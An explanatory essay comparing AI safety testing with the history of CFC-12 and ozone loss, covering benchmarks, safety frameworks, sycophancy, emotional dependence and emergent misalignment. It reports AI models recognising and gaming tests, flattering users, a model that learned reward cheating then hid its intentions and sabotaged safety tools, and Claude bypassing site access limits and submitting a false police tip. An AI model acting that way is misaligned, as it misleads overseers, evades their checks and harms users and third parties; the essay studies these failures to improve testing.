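Tests for a named harm can work very well. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards on had always refused, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence.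 The assessment took less than three weeks.

### 210 safety benchmarks

Published benchmarks also concentrate on named harms. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them into four groups, based on whether people are aware of the risks tested and whether they understand them, meaning that they have evidence of how the risks occur. This grouping is known as the Rumsfeld matrix, after the US defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".

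| What the benchmark does | Name in the matrix | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for a known harm | Known knowns | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreaks |
| Searches for new forms of a known harm | Known unknowns | 33 | A program that keeps inventing jailbreaks |
| Draws on neglected research findings | Unknown knowns | 5 | A test on data unlike the training data |
| Looks for unforeseen behaviour | Unknown unknowns | 2 | Several models interacting freely |

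The 170 benchmarks can detect anticipated harms, but a fixed list of questions goes out of date. Once developers have trained a model to resist the jailbreaks on the list, a high score shows little about how the model would respond to a new one, and the harm becomes mismeasured. The 33 benchmarks that search for new forms of a known harm reduce this problem. For example, a program might reword a forbidden request thousands of times and keep the versions the model answers, though somebody still has to decide which requests to forbid.

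The five benchmarks that draw on neglected findings cover harms that otherwise go untested. For example, researchers have long known that models do worse on data unlike their training data, but safety testers seldom use this finding. Findings that pointed to ozone loss were similarly neglected between 1971 and 1974. Testers could fairly easily build more such benchmarks by reading more widely.

Only two benchmarks were designed so that they could reveal a harm nobody had imagined. In one, language models wrote many test questions, which revealed kinds of failure that researchers had not predicted. The other, LLMArena, tests several models together. Yu and colleagues say this method can reveal herding, for example, in which the models follow one another.

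The figure of two probably understates how much people search for new harms. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks, so it is poorly suited to finding surprises. Someone who spends a week trying to make a model do something strange may discover a new harm without producing a benchmark. The count also weights all benchmarks equally, whether every developer uses them or nobody does.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include a statement of which risks they leave out, so a reader could easily mistake a good score on one of the others for a sign of overall safety. The scores are also crude, because the main or only result for 166 benchmarks is the share of answers that pass or fail, and just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. The Underwriters' classes, based on guinea pig tests, were better in this respect because they ranked gases by how poisonous they were.

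### What companies commit to look for

A company can look for new harms without a benchmark. Its safety framework, a document that explains how it will manage catastrophic risks, may show whether it plans to do so. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. The paper gives supporting passages and reasons for each score.

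The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

Most companies scored near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not define a process for detecting other kinds of threats.

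These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, not what they do. A company might search for unknown dangers every day without having promised to, or make the promise and then neglect it. During internal testing, for example, OpenAI's staff noticed a behaviour that was not on the company's list. Its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) sometimes communicated with other agents working for the same user. This did not immediately lead to a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that none of the measurements in its September card capture the behaviour.

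The criteria also reflect a particular view of good practice. Stelling and colleagues, including Campos, adapted them from a proposal by Campos and others, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Those industries had decades to develop their rules, so low scores for AI companies are not surprising. But written commitments matter because they can be enforced in a way that good habits can't. A Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

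### OpenAI's criteria, applied to CFC-12

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses five criteria to choose which capabilities to track, which means measuring them and building safeguards against them. OpenAI says the risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable".

Under these criteria, a risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI's capability to the harm. It is measurable if testers can build an evaluation that tracks it. It is net new if people could not already cause the same harm without advanced AI. The last criterion covers harms that happen immediately or cannot be undone.

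The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. But OpenAI applied the framework's thresholds to GPT-6 Astra in September, as *Path to Astra* explains, and to GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, deals with legal requirements and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

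Suppose General Motors had applied the same criteria to CFC-12 in 1930, with "net new" meaning that existing refrigerants did not already cause the harm:

| Criterion | Poisoning from a leak, in 1930 | Ozone loss, in 1930 | Ozone loss, after June 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | No known pathway | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | No | Largely |
| Severe | For one household | Unknown | Yes |
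| Net new | No | Unknown | Yes, on the scale forecast |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Unknown | Yes, it would last for decades |

General Motors would have tracked neither poisoning nor ozone loss under this framework. It would have left poisoning to ordinary product tests, because a leak endangers only the people nearby and the older refrigerants were worse. Ozone loss would have failed the first criterion, which requires a pathway to harm, because a chemist could have pointed out only that the gas was unusually stable. The company could not have applied the other criteria, such as severity, to a harm that nobody had described.

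After Molina and Rowland published their argument, ozone loss met the criteria very well, and it was the kind of large, hard-to-reverse harm the framework is meant to catch. But requiring a causal pathway would have kept it off the list for the previous 44 years, when people had either not imagined the harm or not yet pieced together how it would happen. Such a delay does the most damage when the harm cannot be undone.

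Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, similarly objects that the framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". OpenAI also lists research categories for dangers that do not yet meet all the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revised framework for emphasising emerging threats such as AI systems that copy themselves. These threats are less well understood than cyberattacks, but they have also been named already.

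OpenAI has criteria because it must set priorities. Testers have limited time, and nobody can set a threshold or design a safeguard for a danger that hasn't been described. In 1930, refrigerants were killing people. If General Motors had studied the upper atmosphere instead of testing refrigerants on guinea pigs, it might have sold another poisonous one and still learned nothing about ozone, because the chemistry was not yet known.

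This is a good argument for spending most of the effort, but not all of it, on grave dangers that people already know about. Rowland and Molina found the harm quickly and cheaply once the necessary facts were available. A small budget for investigating odd or persistent properties would have taken little away from the tests for toxicity and flammability.

### Test results and real use

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release, even when testers check for them.

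Most tests examine a model without the people who will use it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that fixed questions cannot capture harms that develop over many exchanges. When people do take part, they usually judge the model's answers as outside observers. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output, but the exercise typically ends when they succeed, without checking whether a person could use the output to cause harm.

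Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more uplift studies, with the result expressed as a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without the model)

If 10% of volunteers complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it with the model as well, U is 3. If nobody can do it without the model but some can with it, U is infinite. The paper treats this as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability. For ethical reasons, the volunteers have to work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, so the result depends on how well the substitute matches the real task. These studies also take months, while new models appear much faster.

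Developers have addressed some of these objections. In OpenAI's mental health tests, for example, a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation, and every reply the model gives counts towards the result. This is closer to real use than a single question, but a simulated user does not become dependent on the model or act on its advice.

The tests also share a limitation of the guinea pig chamber, in that the result is the same however widely the company sells the product. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. At that scale, rare failures become common. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.06%. At a million tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 630 flags a day. (The public gives the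 model different tasks, so the real rate could be higher or lower.)

Multiplication works for harms that simply add up, but it would not reveal a harm that appears only when very many people use a model at once.

### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. No refrigerant can do this, since CFC-12 has the same properties in a glass jar as in a kitchen. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass and then cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

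Models now commonly show signs of recognising tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI, examined GPT-6 Astra in six simulated situations. At the model's highest reasoning setting, its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of recognising tests.

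Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in its simulation of staff tasks, it excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, but the check misses any case in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

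A test can also overstate danger. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. But the model often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that they are, the test overstates the danger. The Institute was still investigating whether this was the case.

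When a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test mismeasures the harm, as tests on guinea pigs mismeasured Freon-12's effect on the heart. Researchers could correct the Freon-12 error by testing dogs instead, but switching to another test of a model does not help if the model recognises that one too.

### Product testing as a model for AI

Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that product testing is inadequate on its own. Companies usually build a product, test it, and then either release it or send it back for more work. This approach assumes that the tests reveal how the product will behave, and that the product can do little damage until it is on sale. Korzekwa thinks both assumptions fail for advanced AI.

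Korzekwa counters the first with examples of systems that only seemed to work. Researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. In another experiment, a researcher checked each mutant digital organism in a separate test environment to try to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop copying themselves there. Both systems were far simpler than current models, so neither needed anything like a human motive to defeat its test.

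The second assumption fails if an AI can affect the outside world during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal tests. For General Motors, by contrast, testing Freon-12 before the first sale would have been early enough, because Midgley's first few grams could not have harmed the ozone layer, but nobody knew then what to test for.

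Developers have since started running some checks earlier. OpenAI now requires a model of this kind to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. These tests check for behaviour the model's makers did not intend. OpenAI also monitors the model during training. This partly answers Korzekwa's point about timing, but not the point about whether tests predict behaviour. Korzekwa also accepts that product tests may be useful alongside other measures.

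In the essay, Korzekwa worries mainly about a danger that people have already identified, an AI that gains influence its makers did not intend, and doubts that tests can rule it out. The problem with CFC-12 was different because nobody had identified the danger, so more reliable tests for toxicity and flammability would not have helped.

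## Have AI systems passed their tests and then caused harm that was not tested for?

Yes, this has happened at least once on a large scale. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's tests and then flattered users in ways that could harm them. Some users have also become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and models have taken unwanted actions on real websites. Somebody had described each of these dangers beforehand. Emergent misalignment, the finding that most surprised researchers, came from laboratory experiments rather than from a product.

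### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user, posing as someone with an eating disorder, asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

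OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product.

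The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some staff testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and nobody had told the staff testers to look for it. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Outside researchers had been measuring it in language models since at least 2022. Even a simple test, such as contradicting a model's correct answers, might have caught part of the problem, though a model can stick to correct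 answers and still encourage a user's anger.

### Training on approval

The flattery came from the way OpenAI trained the update. During this stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

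Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the training scores two possible answers:

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The training favours honest criticism when approval counts for less than a third of the total and flattery when it counts for more, even though the two answers stay the same.

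OpenAI rewarded answers that users approved of, then ran an A/B test that also depended largely on approval. Agreeable answers had an advantage both times, so the A/B test was a poor check on the reward. Approval played a role rather like that of CFC-12's stability, which helped the gas pass its tests and also let it reach the ozone layer.

CFC-12 was safe in a kitchen, whereas flattery can hurt the same user who clicks the thumbs-up. Approval was therefore an unreliable guide even to whether an answer had helped that user, which is what OpenAI wanted to know. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that their answers look better without being better. The good A/B test result also made OpenAI less inclined to act on its testers' doubts.

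Training is also a stronger kind of selection than a chemist's choice of gas. Midgley's team picked one molecule with fixed properties, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, so the model can end up winning approval in ways nobody intended.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the episode to excessive attention to short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people see through after a week, but it would help less with people who have come to depend on a chatbot, since they may be very satisfied with it.

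### Attachment and crises

Signs of dependence had appeared before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column below applies those percentages to 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave in spring 2025.

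| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. The estimates are also uncertain, because these conversations are so rare that small detection errors can change the results a lot. If the detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000 as psychotic or manic, those mistakes would make up about 70% of the first figure. The system could also miss people who hide their distress, which would make the estimate too low.

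The first two rows are counts of people who were in distress and used ChatGPT. Some of them would have been in distress anyway, and a few may have been better off for having something to talk to in the middle of the night. People can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but attachment doesn't necessarily harm them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's best evidence about cause is a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The chatbot's humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had suspected it was a cause. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

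This could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier, or that lonely people use a chatbot more. To separate the two, researchers would need to assign people to heavy or light use at random, which raises an ethical problem because the assigned use might harm them. Some OpenAI employees also thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The researchers suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but OpenAI did not act on this until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

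There is better evidence that the model sometimes responded badly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. A reply that encourages a delusion is a failure even if the delusion did not start with the chatbot. It is still unclear how much such replies worsened people's health.

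OpenAI had long tested its models' replies about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, it announced it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. On the new tests, the previous version of GPT-5, which was already in public use, gave the desired kind of reply in 27% of difficult mental health conversations and 50% of those about emotional reliance. An updated version scored 92% and 97%.

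The low scores exaggerate how often the older version failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong. The high scores also call for some caution, because the company defined a good reply, trained the model on that definition and then scored the result. In a separate comparison, clinicians found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in mental health conversations and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

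Emotional dependence was an untested harm, although there had been signs of it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, had described people becoming attached to it. During OpenAI's testing in 2024, outside testers of the new voice told the chatbot "I'll miss you" as they finished. These remarks helped prompt the study with MIT, but OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before then. Tests for suicidal crises did exist, but if they relied mainly on short exchanges, they mismeasured the danger in long ones.

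The way people used the product had also changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This change made the original tests less adequate, as happened with CFCs when they were used in spray cans.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that teaching a model one narrow fault can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20% of the time.

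Researchers at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and control copies on correct answers to the same kinds of question. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

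The models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike the controls. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. They are also harder to spot, which makes it harder to prevent the problem by reading through the data.

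Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 or so that had become most active after the bad training and tested what each one did. The feature with the strongest effect corresponded to a "toxic persona". Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the retrained models suppressed them.

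A plausible explanation is that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards such a character, who also has bad ideas about money and power. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found support for this in a smaller model. After bad training, 27.7% of its answers were misaligned, but none were when Nadaf blocked the internal pattern associated with the character throughout training. Adding the pattern to a model that had received no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

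But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, which may be part of why it prevented misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that bad training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, whether or not it also moves the model towards a darker one. The retrained models do not misbehave all the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so any single rate depends heavily on what the researchers ask.

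These were all laboratory findings, and the researchers supplied the bad training data on purpose. Wang and colleagues found that as few as 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Training on data written by people, rather than generated for the experiment, caused broad misalignment only under certain conditions.

Later work came closer to ordinary practice. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks used to develop Claude and studied what happened when it learned to earn rewards by cheating. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

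Emergent misalignment produces malicious answers, a harm that was anticipated and that ordinary safety tests look for, but nobody seems to have expected its cause. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code would naturally test the code, but might see no reason to ask the model about ruling the world. If it repeated the full set of safety tests after the fine-tuning, it would have a good chance of noticing the malicious answers. The experiments that revealed emergent misalignment harmed no members of the public.

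### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways it should not have. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the model submitted sensitive forms, bypassed access limits or exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported that summer.

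Most of the cases followed a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already been released to the public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that on 18 July the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later.

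Some of Anthropic's evaluations had access to live websites, so the tests themselves could do harm, unlike a guinea pig experiment in a closed chamber. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company has also built a program that detects attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks them and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

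Korzekwa had warned in 2023 that an AI could affect the outside world before its release, and OpenAI's simulated workplace tests measure whether a model respects a barrier, so "untested" is the best description of the false tip but not a perfect one. A tester who wants to know whether a model can fill in a form may not think to check who receives it. Using copies of the websites would have been enough to prevent the harm, but would have made the tests less realistic.

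### How many of the cases resemble CFCs?

None of the cases combines all three things that made CFC-12 troubling: a widely used product, tests that were right about what they measured, and a serious harm that nobody had thought of.

| Case | How it came to light | How it escaped testing |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | Untested, with false reassurance from the A/B test |
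| Emotional dependence | Users' emails and a study | Untested until 2025 |
| Poor replies in suicidal crises | Failures in real conversations | Probably mismeasured in long conversations |
| Emergent misalignment | Laboratory experiments | Known harm, unimagined cause |
| Actions on real websites | Anthropic's report | Untested on live sites |

Emergent misalignment is the case most like CFCs in how unexpected it was, but it involved no product and no victims. The flattering update caused harm in the way most similar to CFCs, because the quality that scored well also did the damage, but its makers knew about the danger.

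Whether a harm counts as unimagined or only untested depends partly on how specific an earlier description of it must be. People have long speculated about thinking machines, so if any description will do, one remark about a lonely person falling for a computer is enough to show that emotional dependence had been imagined. A stricter rule might require a description precise enough to build a test from. Under that rule, sycophancy would still count as untested rather than unimagined, since researchers had already built tests for it. Emotional dependence would be a borderline case, because OpenAI's researchers were still working out what to measure in 2024.

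A more serious objection is that the table cannot include harms that nobody has imagined yet. In 1965 a careful engineer listing the dangers of refrigerants could have included the poisonings by sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, the phosgene that forms when Freon-12 passes through a flame, and perhaps Kehoe's volunteer with the irregular heartbeat. Every item would have been a known danger that somebody had neglected or measured badly. The engineer might have concluded that wider reading and better tests would be enough, even though CFCs were already accumulating in the air.

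The table still has some value despite this objection, because a harm that nobody imagined when the tests were written can be added to such a list once somebody discovers it, as ozone loss was in 1974. If AI products often caused unimagined harms that became apparent within a year or two, some of the well-documented cases should involve them. None do, but this is only modest evidence that such harms are uncommon, because these few cases are not a random sample and companies choose much of what they publish about their own failures.

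The table provides almost no evidence about harms that take longer to appear. ChatGPT has been on the market for four years, and Freon-12 still had an excellent safety record after that long on sale, in the mid-1930s.

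## Does faster feedback protect AI testing from the same mistake?

Faster feedback protects against unforeseen harms that show up soon and stop once the developer changes the model. OpenAI, for example, took only days to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Faster feedback helps much less when the damage builds up so slowly that nobody connects it to the model, or when it outlasts the model. Damage from CFCs is similarly long-lasting, and the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably take until the 2060s to recover.

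### Five stages from release to recovery

A product's feedback lag is the time from its release to the correction of a harm it causes. The table divides this lag into five stages for CFCs, where the harm is Antarctic ozone loss, and for two of the AI cases described earlier.

| Stage | CFCs | Flattering update to GPT-4o | False tip to the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to harm | About 45 years, from the early 1930s to the mid-1970s | Probably hours | About nine months after the model went on sale |
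| Harm to detection | About 9 years, to 1985 | 2 days | Less than 12 weeks |
| Detection to explanation | The explanation came first, in 1974 | About 5 days | By October 2026 |
| Explanation to action | 13 years, to 1987 | The action came first, a day after detection | By October 2026 |
| Action to recovery | About 79 years | About a day to restore the old model | Almost nothing to repair |

The start of the harm is the least certain date in the history of CFCs. The simulations by Guan and colleagues show a detectable loss of Antarctic ozone by 1976. But in the upper stratosphere, the downward trend in ozone from 1950 to 1964 was already about 11 times the size of natural variation, and much of the chlorine that caused it came from carbon tetrachloride.

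The stages do not always come in this order. Lovelock found CFCs over the Atlantic in 1971 but did not identify a harm. Molina and Rowland explained the harm in 1974, 11 years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone loss. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o on a Monday and published its detailed explanation that Friday. A software company can bring back the previous version without knowing what is wrong with the new one. But CFC-12 had replaced sulphur dioxide, which nobody in 1974 wanted to use again.

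People detected GPT-4o's flattery quickly because it appeared on users' screens. The false tip took longer to discover, even though Anthropic was running the model itself. The police never saw the tip, so they could not complain about it. Even with fast software, feedback can be slow if nobody who would recognise the harm can see it.

### How Halley's records revealed the loss

In 1977 the British Antarctic Survey hired Jonathan Shanklin, a 24-year-old physicist, to check a backlog of handwritten ozone readings from Halley. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an article from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, describes how he used them. The Survey was planning an open day, and people were worried that spray cans or exhaust from Concorde, the supersonic airliner, might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely. To reassure visitors, he compared the latest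 readings with those from a decade or more earlier, expecting them to match, but found that they differed.

A single odd year might have been a fluke, so Shanklin worked through the rest of the backlog. Spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s, and by 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin at first thought the decline was peculiar to Antarctica. His head of department, Joe Farman, thought it essential to publish the finding in *Nature*, and the paper appeared in May 1985.

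The record was convincing partly because it ran unbroken from 1956, which let Shanklin distinguish a steady decline from an unusual spring. The Survey had also measured winds and temperatures, which had not shifted during the five years of steepest decline, so Farman doubted that moving air could explain the decline. But the decline was on paper before anyone plotted it, which shows that detection can lag behind measurement.

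### The data that NASA did not throw away

RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, uses statements from members of NASA's satellite team to correct a popular story about the discovery of the ozone loss. In that story, a NASA satellite had recorded the loss, but software rejected the low readings as errors, and nobody at NASA noticed until British scientists published their own.

The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept it. (A hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.) Nobody had observed a value below 200 units before 1983, and the team had no calibration for air with so little ozone.

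The team began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984 and noticed a large increase in flagged readings. They suspected the sensor, so they compared its readings with measurements from the ground. Halley's data were not public, and the only Antarctic readings available to them in real time came from the South Pole. The instrument there showed a normal level of about 300 units, so the satellite appeared to be wrong. In 1986 the South Pole group reported that its readings were invalid because somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument.

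By December 1984 the satellite team trusted its data enough to submit a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The Halley paper came out five months after the submission, before the conference took place. Farman was less charitable to NASA in an interview, saying that its software had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking, though he agreed that NASA had not deleted the readings. The conference summary is better evidence than anyone's memory, since it was submitted before the Halley paper came out.

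Other warnings were also missed. Shigeru Chubachi measured very low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982 and showed the results on a poster in Greece in 1984. One reader of RealClimate writes that people at the conference told Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration. The British group wrote to NASA in October 1983 and received a reply, but P.K. Bhartia of the satellite team later said he had not known that Farman was collecting data.

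So the delay came mainly from poor communication and one faulty but reassuring measurement. OpenAI's favourable A/B test had much the same effect in the GPT-4o episode. Faster data would have helped NASA, and according to RealClimate, real-time publication and email would expose such an ozone loss much sooner today. But OpenAI had fast data and still trusted the wrong measurement.

### From the treaty to recovery

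Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the Halley paper. The cause of the Antarctic ozone loss was in dispute for much of that time. According to RealClimate, NASA's research flights over Antarctica produced definitive evidence that chlorine was the cause only in 1987.

UKRI cites a Deloitte estimate that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if the Halley team had not made its discovery when it did. RealClimate disagrees, arguing that NASA, the Japanese or the South Pole group would have reported the loss soon enough. Deloitte's figure looks high, given that NASA was due to present its findings only three months after the Halley paper.

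The treaty first froze production and consumption, and later amendments phased out CFCs worldwide by 2010. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The action came late but still prevented a great deal of harm. UKRI cites a study estimating that continued CFC use would have added 2.5 °C to global temperatures by the end of the century, partly by letting in ultraviolet light that stops plants from growing and storing carbon.

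Recovery means a return to 1980 ozone levels. The 2022 assessment, co-sponsored by WMO, projects recovery by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) introduces the next edition, whose executive summary has been published and whose full report is due at the end of the year. In November 2026 NOAA said the layer was still on track to recover later this century, despite that year's large Antarctic hole. The hole would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been at their 2000 peak. The improvement is clearer in the upper stratosphere, where the rise in ozone from 2000 to 2014 was about 18 times the size of natural variation in simulations by Guan and colleagues.

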